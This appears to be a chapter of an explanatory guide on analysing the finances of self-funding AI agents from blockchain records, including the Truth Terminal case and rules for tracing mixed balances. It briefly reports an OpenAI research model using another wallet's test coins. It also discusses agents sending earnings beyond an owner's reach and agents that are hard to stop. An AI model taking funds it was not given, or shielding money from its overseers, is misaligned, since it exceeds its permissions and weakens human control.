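To find the top-ups in an agent's ledger, the investigator needs a list of the creator's addresses. If an address is missing, money from it will look like a stranger's and could end up in the ledger as outside income.

### Which addresses are the creator's

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
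|---|---|---|
| Creator address declared in the agent's code or registry entry | Somebody named this address as the creator's | The entry may be false, or may name a platform |
| Owner key that can withdraw from the wallet | The key's holder can take the agent's money | The holder may have bought the agent from its creator |
| Account that deployed the wallet contract | Whoever controls that account set up the wallet | Platforms set up wallets for their users |
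| First funder | Where the wallet's first money came from | It may be an exchange, a platform or an early customer |
| Repeated later funding | The sender keeps paying the agent | So do regular customers |

In some agent software, the user enters the creator's address during setup. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program for agents that try to support themselves financially, has a setup wizard where the user enters a name, a first prompt and a creator address. The creator can then add money with the "fund" command. Unless the creator signs a message with that address's key, an owner key is probably better evidence of who the creator is than the address entered at setup.

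In the ERC-8004 registry, the closest thing to a declared creator is the agent's owner, which is sometimes a platform. For example, a contract belonging to the platform Olas holds the tokens of 605 agents, each linked to a separate service. An investigator who treated that contract as the creator would conclude that all 605 agents had the same creator. Xiong and colleagues associate eight of the largest recipients of new tokens with platforms. Those eight received about 10,000 tokens, just under 6% of registrations in the study.

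The owner can also change. Liu recorded 1,961 ownership transfers among the earliest agents in about two weeks, most of them within a day and a half of the first registration. Some of these may be platforms delivering agents, but an owner can also sell an agent. If the buyer takes over the refills, the investigator should count the buyer's refills as creator support from that date, because the agent still depends on a sponsor.

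An owner key is harder to fake. *Agentic wallet contracts*, part of the TON blockchain's documentation, describes a wallet with separate keys for the agent and its owner. The agent's key signs its payments, while the owner can withdraw money using their own ordinary wallet. When deployed, the contract checks that the request came from the listed owner's address. If it didn't, the wallet stays uninitialised and doesn't appear in the public tools for browsing the blockchain. So whoever deployed a working wallet was also its owner, at least at the start.

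The agent's first funder is weaker evidence of who created it. A new address usually needs a little of the blockchain's native coin to pay fees, and the person setting up the agent often sends it. Tracing the money back through intermediate wallets, as Xiong and colleagues did for reviewers, could expose a creator who passes the first payment through a fresh wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded first funders that were smart contracts, which they regarded as infrastructure. If a service covers the agent's fees, the agent may never need the native coin, and the first stablecoin transfer could come from a customer.

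Creators can also fund an agent without using an address of their own. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes wallets that users can fill by buying USDC with a card through the payment company Stripe or by sending money from an exchange. The sender recorded on the blockchain would then presumably be a company that serves many people.

An exchange account can sometimes help show which addresses belong to the same person. Exchanges typically give each customer a deposit address and forward whatever arrives there to a main address. *Tutela* (2022) presents a tool for assessing privacy on Ethereum that uses this pattern to group addresses. The tool identifies likely deposit addresses by looking for ones that receive a payment and soon forward a similar amount to a known exchange. Addresses that pay into the same deposit address very likely have the same owner.

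If an unfamiliar wallet keeps refilling an agent, and that wallet and the creator's declared address both send money to the same deposit address, the creator probably controls the wallet as well as the declared address. But the wallet could also belong to a client who paid the creator's invoice at that deposit address, so the investigator should check whether it sent money there once or many times.

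All such methods rely on assumptions about how people behave. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) examines the common assumption that addresses spending money together in a single transaction have the same owner. If several people combine their payments in one transaction, a method based on this assumption wrongly treats them as one person. According to the paper, such mistakes can lead to missed or false convictions. In an agent's ledger, merging a real client with the creator would make earnings look like top-ups.

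### What a refill looks like

When a creator regularly tops up an agent, the payments tend to come from the same sender, in a fixed or round amount, either on a set schedule or whenever the balance nears zero.

Chainlink, which provides services for smart contracts, publishes a contract that makes such refills automatically. The contract's owner lists the addresses to watch and sets a minimum balance and a top-up amount for each. If a balance falls below the minimum, the contract sends the top-up amount, and it won't refill the same address again until a set time has passed. The suggested minimum and top-up are 5 ether each, and the suggested wait is an hour.

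An investigator who finds such a contract can read the refill rule from its watch list instead of guessing it from the payments. The refills are internal transfers, so they show up only in a trace. Anyone can trigger a refill once the balance is low enough, so the transaction's "from" address may not be the sponsor's. The money belongs to whoever filled the contract, probably its owner. The owner can add any address to the watch list, including that of an agent somebody else launched.

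These refills stop if the contract runs out of ether, its owner pauses it, or the owner stops paying Chainlink to run it. A month without refills may mean that the contract is empty, and the agent could also run out within weeks.

Refills can vary in amount. Ampersend's *Configuration*, a guide to a product for managing agents' wallets, describes automatic top-ups from the user's main account. If a program like this restores the balance to $60 each time, it sends whatever the agent has spent, so refills of different sizes all end at the same balance. A creator who puts $5,000 into the wallet on the first day and never adds more leaves no pattern of refills.

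### Eight transfers of 50 USDC

In a hypothetical case, an agent receives eight transfers of 50 USDC from one unfamiliar address and has no other inflows. Each transfer arrives when the agent's balance is below 10 USDC.

| Day | Days since the last transfer | Spent since the last transfer | Balance just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | – | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 49 | 9 |
| 17 | 7 | 52 | 7 |
| 20 | 3 | 48 | 9 |
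| 23 | 3 | 53 | 6 |
| 30 | 7 | 48 | 8 |
| 44 | 14 | 49 | 9 |
| 51 | 7 | 52 | 7 |

The low balances suggest refills, but a client paying a retainer could produce the same pattern. If a client pays 50 USDC every week and the agent spends about 50 a week, the balance will be near its lowest point just before each payment. The first three transfers fit this explanation.

The later transfers don't fit a weekly retainer. From day 17 to day 23, the agent spent more than twice as fast as before, and the transfers came every three days. After day 30 its spending slowed, and the next transfer took two weeks to arrive. A weekly retainer would have come on days 24, 31 and 38 regardless of what the agent spent. With only weekly payments, the agent would also have run out of money around day 20 or 21.

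Some customers could still produce these gaps. For example, a client might prepay for 50 USDC of work and pay again once that credit runs out. If most of the agent's costs come from that client's work, the payments will follow the agent's spending.

An agent might also look for work only when it is short of money. *Automaton* has several "survival tiers" based on the agent's credit balance. In the "critical" tier, the agent uses its model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue. Customers' payments could then arrive mostly when the balance is low, though they would probably differ in size and come from several addresses.

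The investigator needs job records to settle the matter. If the agent delivered work to this client for each payment, the 400 USDC is probably outside income. If it delivered nothing, and the same address was the wallet's first funder, the money is probably creator support. Without either kind of evidence, a top-up from the creator is still the more likely explanation, because the sender seems to have been watching the balance. But the balance is public, so the sender could be someone else.

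### Agents that fund copies of themselves

Under Conway Research's design, a successful agent can start a copy of itself on a new machine, put money in the copy's wallet and write its first prompt. Because the copy has its own wallet and identity, the original agent looks on the blockchain like the copy's creator or a generous customer.

The money it sends is neither creator support nor income, because it never leaves the family. The investigator should combine the family's accounts before asking who supports it. Here is a month for an invented parent with two children:

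| | Parent | Child A | Child B | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received from customers | $100 | $40 | $0 | $140 |
| Received from the creator | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| Received from the parent | – | $120 | $80 | Internal |
| Sent to the children | $200 | – | – | Internal |
| Running costs | $150 | $130 | $70 | $350 |
| Change in balance | +$50 | +$30 | +$10 | +$90 |

The family earned $140 and cost $350 to run, so it would have lost $210 without the creator. Anyone who looked only at child A and mistook its parent for a customer would see a $30 profit, from $160 of income and $130 of costs.

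Money sent from child to parent or between siblings is internal too. Payments for work within the family don't count as income. If a parent hires its child to write a report, the family earns nothing until an outsider buys the report.

The separate accounts are still worth keeping because a family could lose money overall while one child earns enough from customers to cover its own costs. That child could keep running after the others stopped.

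Copies can also share money with their creator. Qu and colleagues describe three possible arrangements:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps whatever it earns, so the developer gets nothing.
- All the copies use one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can take money out of it, which could stop the copies from running or multiplying.
- Each copy has a private wallet for its own costs. When the balance passes a threshold, it pays part of the surplus as a "tax" into a second wallet that it shares with the developer.

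They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear before full independence, because both let the developer profit. Either one complicates the ledger, since the creator and the agents can spend from the same address. The investigator can treat the shared wallet as the family's, recording the creator's deposits as top-ups and anything the creator takes out as a withdrawal. The ledger should also include the wallet's balance, because the creator could withdraw it at any time.

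### Subtracting what the creator takes out

Counting only top-ups can greatly overstate a creator's support. *Agent Configuration*, another version of Ampersend's guide, describes an Auto-Collect feature that returns unused money to the main account. If the main account sends $50 a day for 30 days and gets $40 back each day, the ledger will show $1,500 of top-ups, although the creator has contributed only $300.

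The creator's net contribution over a period is therefore:

> net contribution = top-ups + bills the creator paid − withdrawals

Suppose a creator sends an agent $400, pays its $150 model bill and withdraws $700. The creator's net contribution is −$150, so on balance the agent paid its creator $150.

A negative figure doesn't prove that the agent earned the money, because the creator may be taking back an earlier deposit. If a creator deposits $1,000 in January and withdraws $600 in March, the figure for March is −$600, but the total since launch is +$400. The investigator should report both. The creator might also be withdrawing money that investors paid for the agent's token, in which case the agent could have no customers.

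An investigator who excludes a reimbursed model bill from creator support must also exclude the repayment from withdrawals. Otherwise, the repayment will look like profit for the creator.

A creator's withdrawals are easy to miss because they may go to an address that never funded the agent. The investigator should apply the same ownership tests to the agent's payees as to its payers. If the agent sends $200 a month to an unfamiliar address and gets no apparent service in return, the address may be its creator's.

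### Who can stop a profitable agent

An agent can pay all its own bills and still be under somebody else's control. Suppose an agent with a TON wallet earns $1,000 a month and spends $400. According to TON, the owner can withdraw the money at any time, replace the agent's key, or deactivate the agent by setting its key to zero. The owner could therefore leave a profitable agent with no money and no way to spend from its wallet. (The contracts are an unaudited preview, and TON recommends its test network for experiments, so there may not be many real cases yet.)

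However, these powers cover only the money still in the wallet. Until the owner intervenes, the agent has complete control of the balance and could send its earnings to an address whose key the owner doesn't have. Disabling the wallet would not recover that money. An investigator who finds an owner key should check whether the agent keeps its savings where the owner can reach them.

The blockchain doesn't show how many people have an ordinary wallet's private key. An *Automaton* agent generates its own wallet when it first starts, but whoever runs the machine could probably copy the key. The creator might then be able to empty the wallet even though no contract lists an owner.

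*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* argues that giving an agent a wallet makes it automated, not autonomous, and that people who say otherwise confuse two meanings of "autonomous". In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning, not just on fixed rules, which the survey calls "intelligence autonomy". People in blockchain call a program autonomous if it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which the survey calls "execution autonomy". Today's agents already have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy.

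A wallet only automates payments, which software can also do through conventional payment systems. The survey accepts the narrower claim that a blockchain can process an agent's payments on the same terms as a person's and makes them harder to block.

This is a good argument against treating a wallet as a sign of independence, but it leaves open whether an agent with an income is harder to stop. The same survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. Funding records can only help show whether the creator can cut off the agent's money. Evidence about who can shut down its servers must come from other sources, such as the hosting company's account records.

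Funding records can show whether the creator could stop the agent by ending payments, and roughly how long that would take. If the parent and two children in the example had combined savings of $630 and the creator's $300 a month stopped, they would lose $210 a month and run out of money in three months, unless they cut costs or found more customers.

The records also show whether the creator has a financial reason to keep the agent running. A creator who spends $300 a month on an agent saves money by shutting it down, but one who receives $600 a month may have all the powers that TON describes and still be reluctant to use them, even after complaints about how the agent makes its money.

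## Outside money that is not payment for work

After an investigator takes the creator's top-ups out of an agent's ledger, the remaining money came from other people, but it may not all be income. People also send money to agents because they want to own a token, support a project or get publicity, and a theft victim never meant to send anything. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to find out what the sender got in return. A customer gets a report or a piece of code, a token buyer gets a token, and a donor may get nothing. Blockchain records help mainly with token buyers, because the token usually moves in the same transaction as the money.

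### Selling the agent's token

Agents often sell their tokens through a trading pool, a smart contract that holds two assets, such as the agent's token and USDC, and lets anyone swap one for the other. In a sale, the agent's wallet sends tokens to the pool, and the pool sends back USDC. The pool therefore appears as the sender of the USDC, but the money came from whoever put USDC into the pool.

Many pools set their prices by keeping the product of their two holdings constant, apart from fees. Suppose a creator opens a pool with 2 million tokens and $5,000, which gives a product of 10 billion. Strangers then pay in another $5,000. With $10,000 in the pool, the product stays at 10 billion only if 1 million tokens remain, so the strangers get the other million and the quoted price becomes one cent per token.

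The agent sells all 4 million of its tokens, which were quoted at $40,000. The pool then holds 5 million tokens, so it keeps $2,000 and pays the agent $8,000. The strangers put in only $5,000, so at least $3,000 of the agent's money must have come from the creator's opening deposit. The simplest way to record the $8,000 is as $5,000 of investor money and $3,000 of creator support.

If the creator sells the tokens and forwards the cash, the transfer will look like a top-up, but it is still investor money. Private sales are easier to mistake for earnings because the buyer pays the agent directly, as a large customer would, and may receive the tokens in a separate transaction days later.

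Token buyers may also want their money back. In August 2026 Shaw Walters, founder of the agent-software company Eliza Labs, announced that its token was dead and that the foundation behind it was dissolving. The token's total quoted value had peaked at more than $2.6 billion in January 2025. According to Cryptoast's *ElizaOS*, the remaining treasury went to settle a class action. The complaint alleged that the project had posed as a venture fund run by an independent AI while Walters and other insiders controlled it. Walters called the demand ridiculous but said he couldn't afford to fight it.

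### Fees from other people's trades

Some platforms that launch tokens charge a fee on each trade and pass part of it to the creator or the agent. These fees typically arrive from a fee contract, either in small amounts or in a lump sum when somebody claims them, and they rise and fall with trading volume. If people trade $200,000 of an agent's token in a month, the fee is 1%, and the agent gets half, it receives $1,000. If the agent costs $400 a month to run and has no other income, it earns two and a half times its costs when the investigator counts the fees as earned income, and nothing when the investigator counts them as outside money.

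The argument for calling trading fees outside income is that strangers keep paying them and the agent doesn't have to give up any tokens. Exchanges count such fees as earnings, so an agent could too. And if the contract pays the agent's wallet directly, the creator may have no way to stop the payments.

The argument against counting these fees as payment for work is that the agent doesn't run the exchange. The pool carries out the trades, and the agent would get its share even if it did nothing. Its posts might increase trading, but then it is promoting a token rather than working for the traders. The fees stop when people lose interest in the token, as token sales do. A creator can also generate fees by trading the token back and forth between private wallets, and the agent's share then looks like outside money.

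The argument against seems stronger, so the investigator should record the fees as investor money. They should go on a separate line so that readers who disagree can reclassify them. The case would be different if an agent ran its own exchange for unrelated tokens, because its fees would then be payment for a service.

### Tokens nobody has sold

An agent can't pay bills with tokens it hasn't sold. In the pool example, the agent's 4 million tokens had a quoted value of $40,000, but selling them brought in only $8,000 and pushed the price down by 96%. An agent's own tokens are especially poor evidence of wealth. If a creator makes a billion tokens, gives almost all of them to the agent and sells a few for a cent each, the agent's tokens will have a quoted value of nearly $10 million.

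Token prices can also collapse before a holder sells. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* reported in January 2025 that the combined value of AI-agent tokens had fallen from about $20 billion to $11.3 billion within days.

Tokens from strangers are another problem because the agent can't refuse them. Anyone can create a token and send some to a well-known wallet, and many people do so hoping for a mention. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* calls this "cheap advertising".

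The investigator should therefore record no cash from such tokens until the agent sells them. Ether and USDC are different because their markets are large enough for an agent to sell its whole balance at close to the quoted price.

### Grants and donations

On the blockchain, a donation of USDC looks like a customer's payment. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a public announcement or a grant letter, and should check what the donor asked for. If a foundation gives an agent $5,000 to see what the agent does, the money is a gift, but $5,000 to build a particular tool may be payment for work.

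The investigator should list gifts separately from other funding. A donor is a kind of sponsor, distinct from the creator and investors, who can decide not to give again. Small tips from thousands of readers are harder to classify, because no single tipper could cut off the agent's funding and some may think they are paying for its posts. The investigator should keep tips separate from both sales and large grants.

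### Truth Terminal

Terminal of Truths, now usually called Truth Terminal, received almost every kind of money described so far. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, built it on one of Meta's Llama models, and it started posting on the social network X in June 2024. It can't post without him. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes how Ayrey prompts it for more replies if it seems about to post something truly horrible, and tries to pick the one that best represents its intent.

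In July 2024 the AI agent Truth Terminal told the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that it needed money. According to the Daily Dot, it asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 to fine-tune its model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator, Andy Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth $50,000, which he has described as an unconditional grant. Ayrey confirmed at the time that the grant was to improve the bot, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

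It's less clear who controlled the bitcoin. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, a 2026 article that doesn't give its sources, says the chatbot made up a bitcoin address and Ayrey then created a real wallet and gave the chatbot access. The Daily Dot couldn't tell whether the chatbot could use the wallet. It found that somebody soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets, which could have been storage or a withdrawal by Ayrey.

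MDZ also says the chatbot's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000. The payment was an operating cost if Ayrey used it to pay an image service, or a withdrawal by the creator if he kept it.

Three months later, on 10 October, an anonymous account replied to one of the chatbot's posts with a link to a new joke coin, GOAT. Ayrey told Walker that he asked the chatbot several times whether it endorsed GOAT, got a yes each time and approved the post. Strangers then sent tokens to the wallet. By 15 October it held 1.93 million GOAT, quoted at about $635,000, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), a post by the blockchain-analysis company Arkham. It also held about $21,000 of other coins, which Arkham suggested people had sent for marketing.

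Arkham says the chatbot created this wallet after another user prompted it to. But IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as writing that the wallet was "managed by me" and that he would transfer it to a legal entity. His statement is better evidence of who could spend the tokens.

The tokens are hard to count as payment for advertising, even though the senders wanted promotion and GOAT got plenty of it. Truth Terminal hadn't agreed to promote anything in return, and most senders probably got no mention. If a promoter had paid 1,000 USDC for an agreed post, that would be outside income.

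The gifts were soon worth far more on paper than the grant. Walker gives two figures for their peak value in 2025, $50 million and $66 million. By comparison, Jin and colleagues counted x402 payments on Base over 30 days and found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, with sellers receiving an average of less than $8 each. At that rate, all the sellers together would need about six and a half years to earn $50 million.

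Truth Terminal couldn't have spent anywhere near its quoted wealth. Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* put the holdings at $43 million in January 2025, spread over more than 500 tokens, and noted that selling them would essentially destroy the projects behind them. One token, BORI, apparently accounted for more than $25 million of the total.

Ayrey found a private buyer for 15 million units of another joke coin, Fartcoin. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the sale closed on 21 January and that the buyer agreed not to resell in a way that affected the market price. Part of the proceeds bought more GOAT. The rest was presumably available for the expenses Ayrey mentioned, such as staff, grants and computer hardware.

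A ledger for Truth Terminal would look something like this:

| Inflow | Classification | Counts as outside income? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of bitcoin from Andreessen, July 2024 | Grant | No |
| GOAT, Fartcoin and hundreds of other tokens from strangers | Unsold gifts, with no cash value recorded | No |
| Cash from the private Fartcoin sale, January 2025 | Investor money | No |
| GOAT bought with part of that cash | Swap, not new money | No |
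| Second grant, June 2025, amount undisclosed | Grant to Ayrey; creator support if he spent it on the agent | No |

The second grant came from Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, name Ayrey as the recipient and say that the program's grants are not investments. Ayrey's research lab has also received money from two venture capital firms and an independent investor. If the lab pays any of Truth Terminal's bills, those payments are creator support.

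The Fartcoin sale is the most debatable entry, because Fartcoin wasn't Truth Terminal's own token. But the chatbot had endorsed it, so buyers were at least partly betting on the attention the chatbot attracted. Treating the cash as a donation instead wouldn't make it outside income either.

Legal control of the assets has been moving to a foundation, the Truth Collective. Ayrey set it up in early 2025 to hold the wallets and intellectual property until the law allows AI systems to own property. He compared the arrangement to a guardianship or conservatorship, according to CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site. In October 2025, Walker still wrote that the foundation "will be" the owner. In June 2026, MDZ wrote that the foundation was managing the assets and that people were still sending tokens.

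Neither article gives a current balance, but the quoted value has probably fallen a lot. GOAT's total value had dropped from more than $1 billion to around $80 million by October 2025. Vasileva reported that Truth Terminal held about 0.5% of the supply, which would be worth about $5 million at the higher value and $400,000 at the lower one.

So Truth Terminal became rich on paper without any known customers. People still control its money and its ability to attract more. If Ayrey stopped approving its posts, it could no longer promote anyone's coin, and the gifts would probably stop.

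### Profits from trading

Somebody sent Truth Terminal its Fartcoin, 20 million units that were worth about $40,000 on arrival, according to CoinGape. Their price then rose. Some press reports nevertheless credited the chatbot with investing skill. CoinGape wrote that it had grown its portfolio through "strategic investments", and The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* called it a "crypto-trading" chatbot.

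On the blockchain, trading profits can look like proceeds from token sales, because both come out of a pool. To tell them apart, the investigator must find out how the agent got the tokens it sold. If it bought them, any profit is a trading gain. If it created them or received them as gifts, and their price depends on interest in the agent, the proceeds are investor money.

The distinction can involve a lot of money. The 15 million Fartcoin that Ayrey sold were worth about $30,000 when they arrived and $21.75 million at the price quoted two days after the sale. An investigator who recorded the difference as a trading gain would conclude that Truth Terminal could pay for computing at a dollar an hour for more than 2,000 years without a sponsor.

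When an agent does trade, the investigator has to separate its profit from its capital:

> trading gain = closing value − opening value − money added + money taken out

Suppose an agent's trading account opens the month with $2,000 saved from customers' payments. The creator immediately adds $8,000. At the end of the month the agent takes out $500 for bills, leaving $10,100. The balance has grown by $8,100, but the trading gain is only $600. The $8,000 is creator support, even if the agent later withdraws it from an exchange that appears as the sender.

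The $600 may also have little to do with skill. If the agent mostly held ether and ether rose 6% that month, it would have made about as much by doing nothing. It can still pay bills with the money, but the price could fall the next month. Losses have to count too, so an agent that makes $600 one month and loses $700 the next has lost $100 over the two months.

Most of the profit also depends on the creator's capital. The agent made $600, a 6% return on $10,000. With only its own $2,000, the same return would have brought in $120. If the agent costs $400 a month to run, it can cover its costs only while the creator's money stays in the account. The investigator should therefore report the gain together with the capital the creator could withdraw.

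### Stolen money and computing

Stolen money can look like an ordinary payment. A thief with the victim's private key can sign a valid transfer. In a fraud, the victim sends the money willingly and may even have ordered a service, but the service never arrives. The investigator can look for proof of delivery, complaints from people who paid, and reports that link the sending addresses to known thefts.

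Stolen computing doesn't appear among the inflows. The investigator can price it the same way as a borrowed server and enter the amount twice, once as an operating cost and once as stolen funds.

None of this is outside income, because the victims didn't agree to buy anything. Counting it would make a thief look like a business with customers. The money is also less secure than earnings, since an issuer may freeze stolen stablecoins and a hosting company may shut down a misused machine.

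Until that happens, stolen money pays for a server as well as any other money. An agent may take it without being told to steal. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model ran out of test coins, which have no market value, and used coins from another wallet.

### Why one ratio isn't enough

Investigators who ask whether an agent pays its own way may want to know whether people value its work enough to pay for it, or whether it could keep running if its sponsors stopped paying. Earned coverage, which compares outside income with the agent's full operating cost, addresses the first question. Sponsor-free coverage, which adds trading gains and stolen funds to that income, addresses the second.

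Here are four invented agents that each cost $400 a month to run:

| Agent | Money received in the month | Earned coverage | Sponsor-free coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $420 from customers | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Trader | $100 from customers, $350 in trading gains | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| Thief | $500 in stolen funds | 0 | 1.25 |
| Token seller | $5,000 from token buyers | 0 | 0 |

If a report gave only earned coverage, the thief would look as dependent on sponsors as the token seller, even though the thief's creator couldn't stop it by cutting off funding. If the report gave only sponsor-free coverage, the thief would look healthier than the freelancer, and readers couldn't tell that it had no customers.

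The token seller scores zero on both ratios but could run for twelve and a half months on its $5,000. An investigator who wants to know how soon an agent would stop running therefore also needs its cash balance.

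## Tracing sources through a mixed balance

An agent's cash balance helps show how long it could run without new money. But once the creator's money and the customers' money share a wallet, blockchain records don't show how much of the remaining balance came from each. This matters because an agent whose balance came mostly from customers would seem to be supporting itself. The USDC contract stores only one balance for each address. If an empty wallet receives 100 from the creator and 50 from a customer, its balance is 150. If the agent then spends 90, the balance falls to 60, and nothing in the record links the 90 to either deposit.

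*Proof of Source of Funds* (2026) explains that each address on an Ethereum-type blockchain has a single merged balance. Bitcoin payments are a little easier to trace, because each one stays a separate item until its owner spends it. The difficulty starts when somebody combines several items in one transaction.

An English judge took a different view of USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, Farnhill (2024) accepted that Tether could identify individual units in a mixed wallet, though he called the evidence thin. Nobody at the trial produced records of individual units, and it's hard to see what such records would contain, because USDT's contract on Ethereum also stores only balances.

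### Four rules for dividing a balance

To say whose money is left, an investigator has to adopt a rule about which money the agent spent.

First-in-first-out (FIFO) assumes that the oldest money leaves first. The rule comes from Clayton's Case, an English decision of 1816. When one of a bank's partners died, the bank owed a customer named Clayton about £1,700. Clayton kept making deposits and withdrawals, and took out more than that sum before the bank went bankrupt. The judge matched his withdrawals with his oldest deposits, so the bank had repaid the old debt and the dead partner's estate owed him nothing.

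The judge added that Clayton could have asked the bank to charge each withdrawal to his latest deposit instead, a method called last-in-first-out (LIFO).

The other two rules come from research on stolen bitcoin. *Towards Risk Scoring of Bitcoin Transactions* (Möser, Böhme and Breuker, 2014) considers what would happen if shops and exchanges refused blacklisted coins. Suppose somebody combines three payments of one bitcoin each, one of which was stolen. The combined payment is worthless under the all-or-nothing rule, which the paper calls "poison", and worth two bitcoin under the proportional rule, which it calls "haircut". Poison can greatly exaggerate the amount stolen. In one of the paper's examples, a theft of 7 bitcoin invalidates 20.

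Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed introduced FIFO to this research in 2018, when they applied Clayton's Case to the blockchain in *Making Bitcoin Legal*. They traced the coins from 132 well-known crimes up to 2016. For a theft of 46,653 bitcoin from the hosting company Linode, the haircut rule marked about 2.7 million addresses as holding some stolen money, while FIFO marked about 372,000. They concluded that FIFO is much more precise. A shorter list is easier to act on, but it doesn't show that FIFO found the right addresses.

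### One balance, four answers

Suppose a wallet receives 100 from the creator and then 50 from customers. It spends 90 and receives another 30 from customers. The final balance is 90.

| Rule | Where the 90 spent came from | Creator's part of the final 90 | Creator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 90 from the creator | 10 | 11% |
| Proportional (haircut) | 60 from the creator, 30 from customers | 40 | 44% |
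| LIFO | 50 from customers, 40 from the creator | 60 | 67% |
| All-or-nothing (poison) | No division | 90 | 100% |

The poison method counts 100% of the balance as creator money because some creator money entered the wallet. An investigator who marked the customers' money instead would count 100% as customer money. On an Ethereum-type blockchain, anyone could also "poison" an agent's whole balance by sending it a cent.

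Even "proportional" is ambiguous. The table divides the money at the moment of spending, but English courts sometimes use a simpler method that ignores timing and divides whatever is left according to what each person is owed. Here the creator put in 100 of the 180, so the creator's share under that method would be 56%.

The order of the deposits matters too. If the customers' 50 had arrived just before the creator's 100, with the agent's income and costs unchanged, the creator's share would be 67% under FIFO and 11% under LIFO.

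Courts use these rules to decide who should bear a loss, not to establish which answer is true. Farnhill writes that FIFO is acceptable between innocent victims because it is equally arbitrary to all of them. When a trustee mixes trust money with personal money, English courts usually presume that the trustee spent the personal money first. But if the trustee's first purchase was a good investment and the rest of the money is gone, the beneficiaries can claim the investment, as though the trustee had spent the trust money first. Switching the order to favor the beneficiaries makes sense when the trustee has done wrong. An investigator studying an agent's finances usually has no loss to share out, so has no similar reason to prefer one order.

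### Why totals are better evidence

The investigator can avoid the problem by comparing totals for the period. In the example, the customers paid 80 and the agent spent 90. If the 90 was its full operating cost, its earnings fell 10 short of it. That result is the same under every rule and order of deposits. People usually want to know whether the agent could have managed without its creator, and this comparison comes closer to answering that.

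The source of an agent's remaining balance can make the agent look more or less self-supporting than it is. Suppose a creator sends an agent $90, customers then pay it $10, and it spends $90 on its model. Under FIFO, the remaining $10 is all customers' money, even though customer payments equaled only a ninth of the agent's costs.

Suppose a creator gives an agent $500 at launch and nothing afterwards. Each week the agent earns $100 from customers and then spends $100, so it covers its costs from the first week. Under LIFO and poison, the whole balance counts as the creator's money forever. Under FIFO, none of the balance counts as the creator's after five weeks. Under the proportional rule, the creator's share is still 16% after ten weeks and never reaches zero.

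Totals still depend on the period chosen, but readers can see the dates and ask for different ones. A statement such as "89% of the balance came from customers" does not show which rule produced the figure.

### Looking behind an intermediate wallet

Tracing is still useful when the agent receives money from an unfamiliar wallet and the investigator wants to know where that money came from. The first step is to find out who controls the wallet. If the creator does, all the money the agent receives from it is creator support, even if the creator earned that money as salary. If an independent customer controls it and is paying for work, the payment is outside income, even if the customer got the money by selling the creator a bicycle.

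The choice among the four rules matters when the wallet only passes on other people's money. Suppose a shared wallet receives $300 from the creator, then $700 from a client company, and then sends the agent $200. The creator's share of that $200 is all of it under FIFO, none of it under LIFO, and $60 under the proportional rule.

Sometimes arithmetic narrows the answer without any rule. If the same wallet had sent the agent $900, at least $200 must have come from the creator, because the company put in only $700. The creator's part also can't exceed $300. The investigator can report this range of $200 to $300. (Poison would mark all $900, three times what the creator paid in.)

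An investigator who uses a rule should choose it before looking at the results and apply it to every transfer. The D'Aloia case shows what can go wrong otherwise. Fabrizio D'Aloia said that fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million of cryptocurrency from him, and he sued Bitkub, an exchange he believed had received some of it. His expert witness followed the money through a series of wallets. One of them held about 781,000 USDT when a deposit of 183,000 arrived, supposedly including some of D'Aloia's money. After a few smaller transfers, another 500,000 came in. The wallet then sent out 400,000, and the expert treated that payment as containing D'Aloia's money and followed it.

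The expert wrote in his report that he had used FIFO. But under FIFO the 400,000 came entirely from the opening balance, about 730,000 of which was still there. Under LIFO it came from the deposit of 500,000. Under the proportional rule, about 49,000 of it came from the deposit of 183,000.

D'Aloia's lawyers later explained that the expert ignored opening balances and other people's deposits, and looked for the largest outgoing payment. Farnhill pointed out that an expert working for the owner of the 500,000 could have used the same method to claim the same payment. "FIFO is not about choice – it is a mechanical exercise," he wrote. He accepted that other methods could be acceptable if they treated victims comparably and were supported by proper evidence. But he found this one unreliable, and the tracing claim against Bitkub failed.

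Software doesn't remove the need for these choices. The amount D'Aloia claimed from Bitkub fell by more than half as the expert's conclusions changed, and the expert attributed much of the change to having first used a different tracing program. Someone who wants an agent to look independent could try several rules or programs and publish the most flattering result.

### How far back to go

A trace can continue through several wallets. Fu et al. (2026), in *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, describe a FIFO-style method for following money on Ethereum in either direction. Applied to a payment that an agent received, the backward version would go roughly like this:

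1. List the transfers that reached the sender's address before the payment.
2. Use FIFO to work out which of those transfers supplied the money.
3. If the sender got the money by swapping another asset, follow that asset instead.
4. Repeat at the previous address, carrying back only the amount that FIFO assigns to it.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a haircut trace can't run backwards because it loses information. With the full ledger, an investigator could still calculate each source's share, but the list of sources would grow at almost every step.

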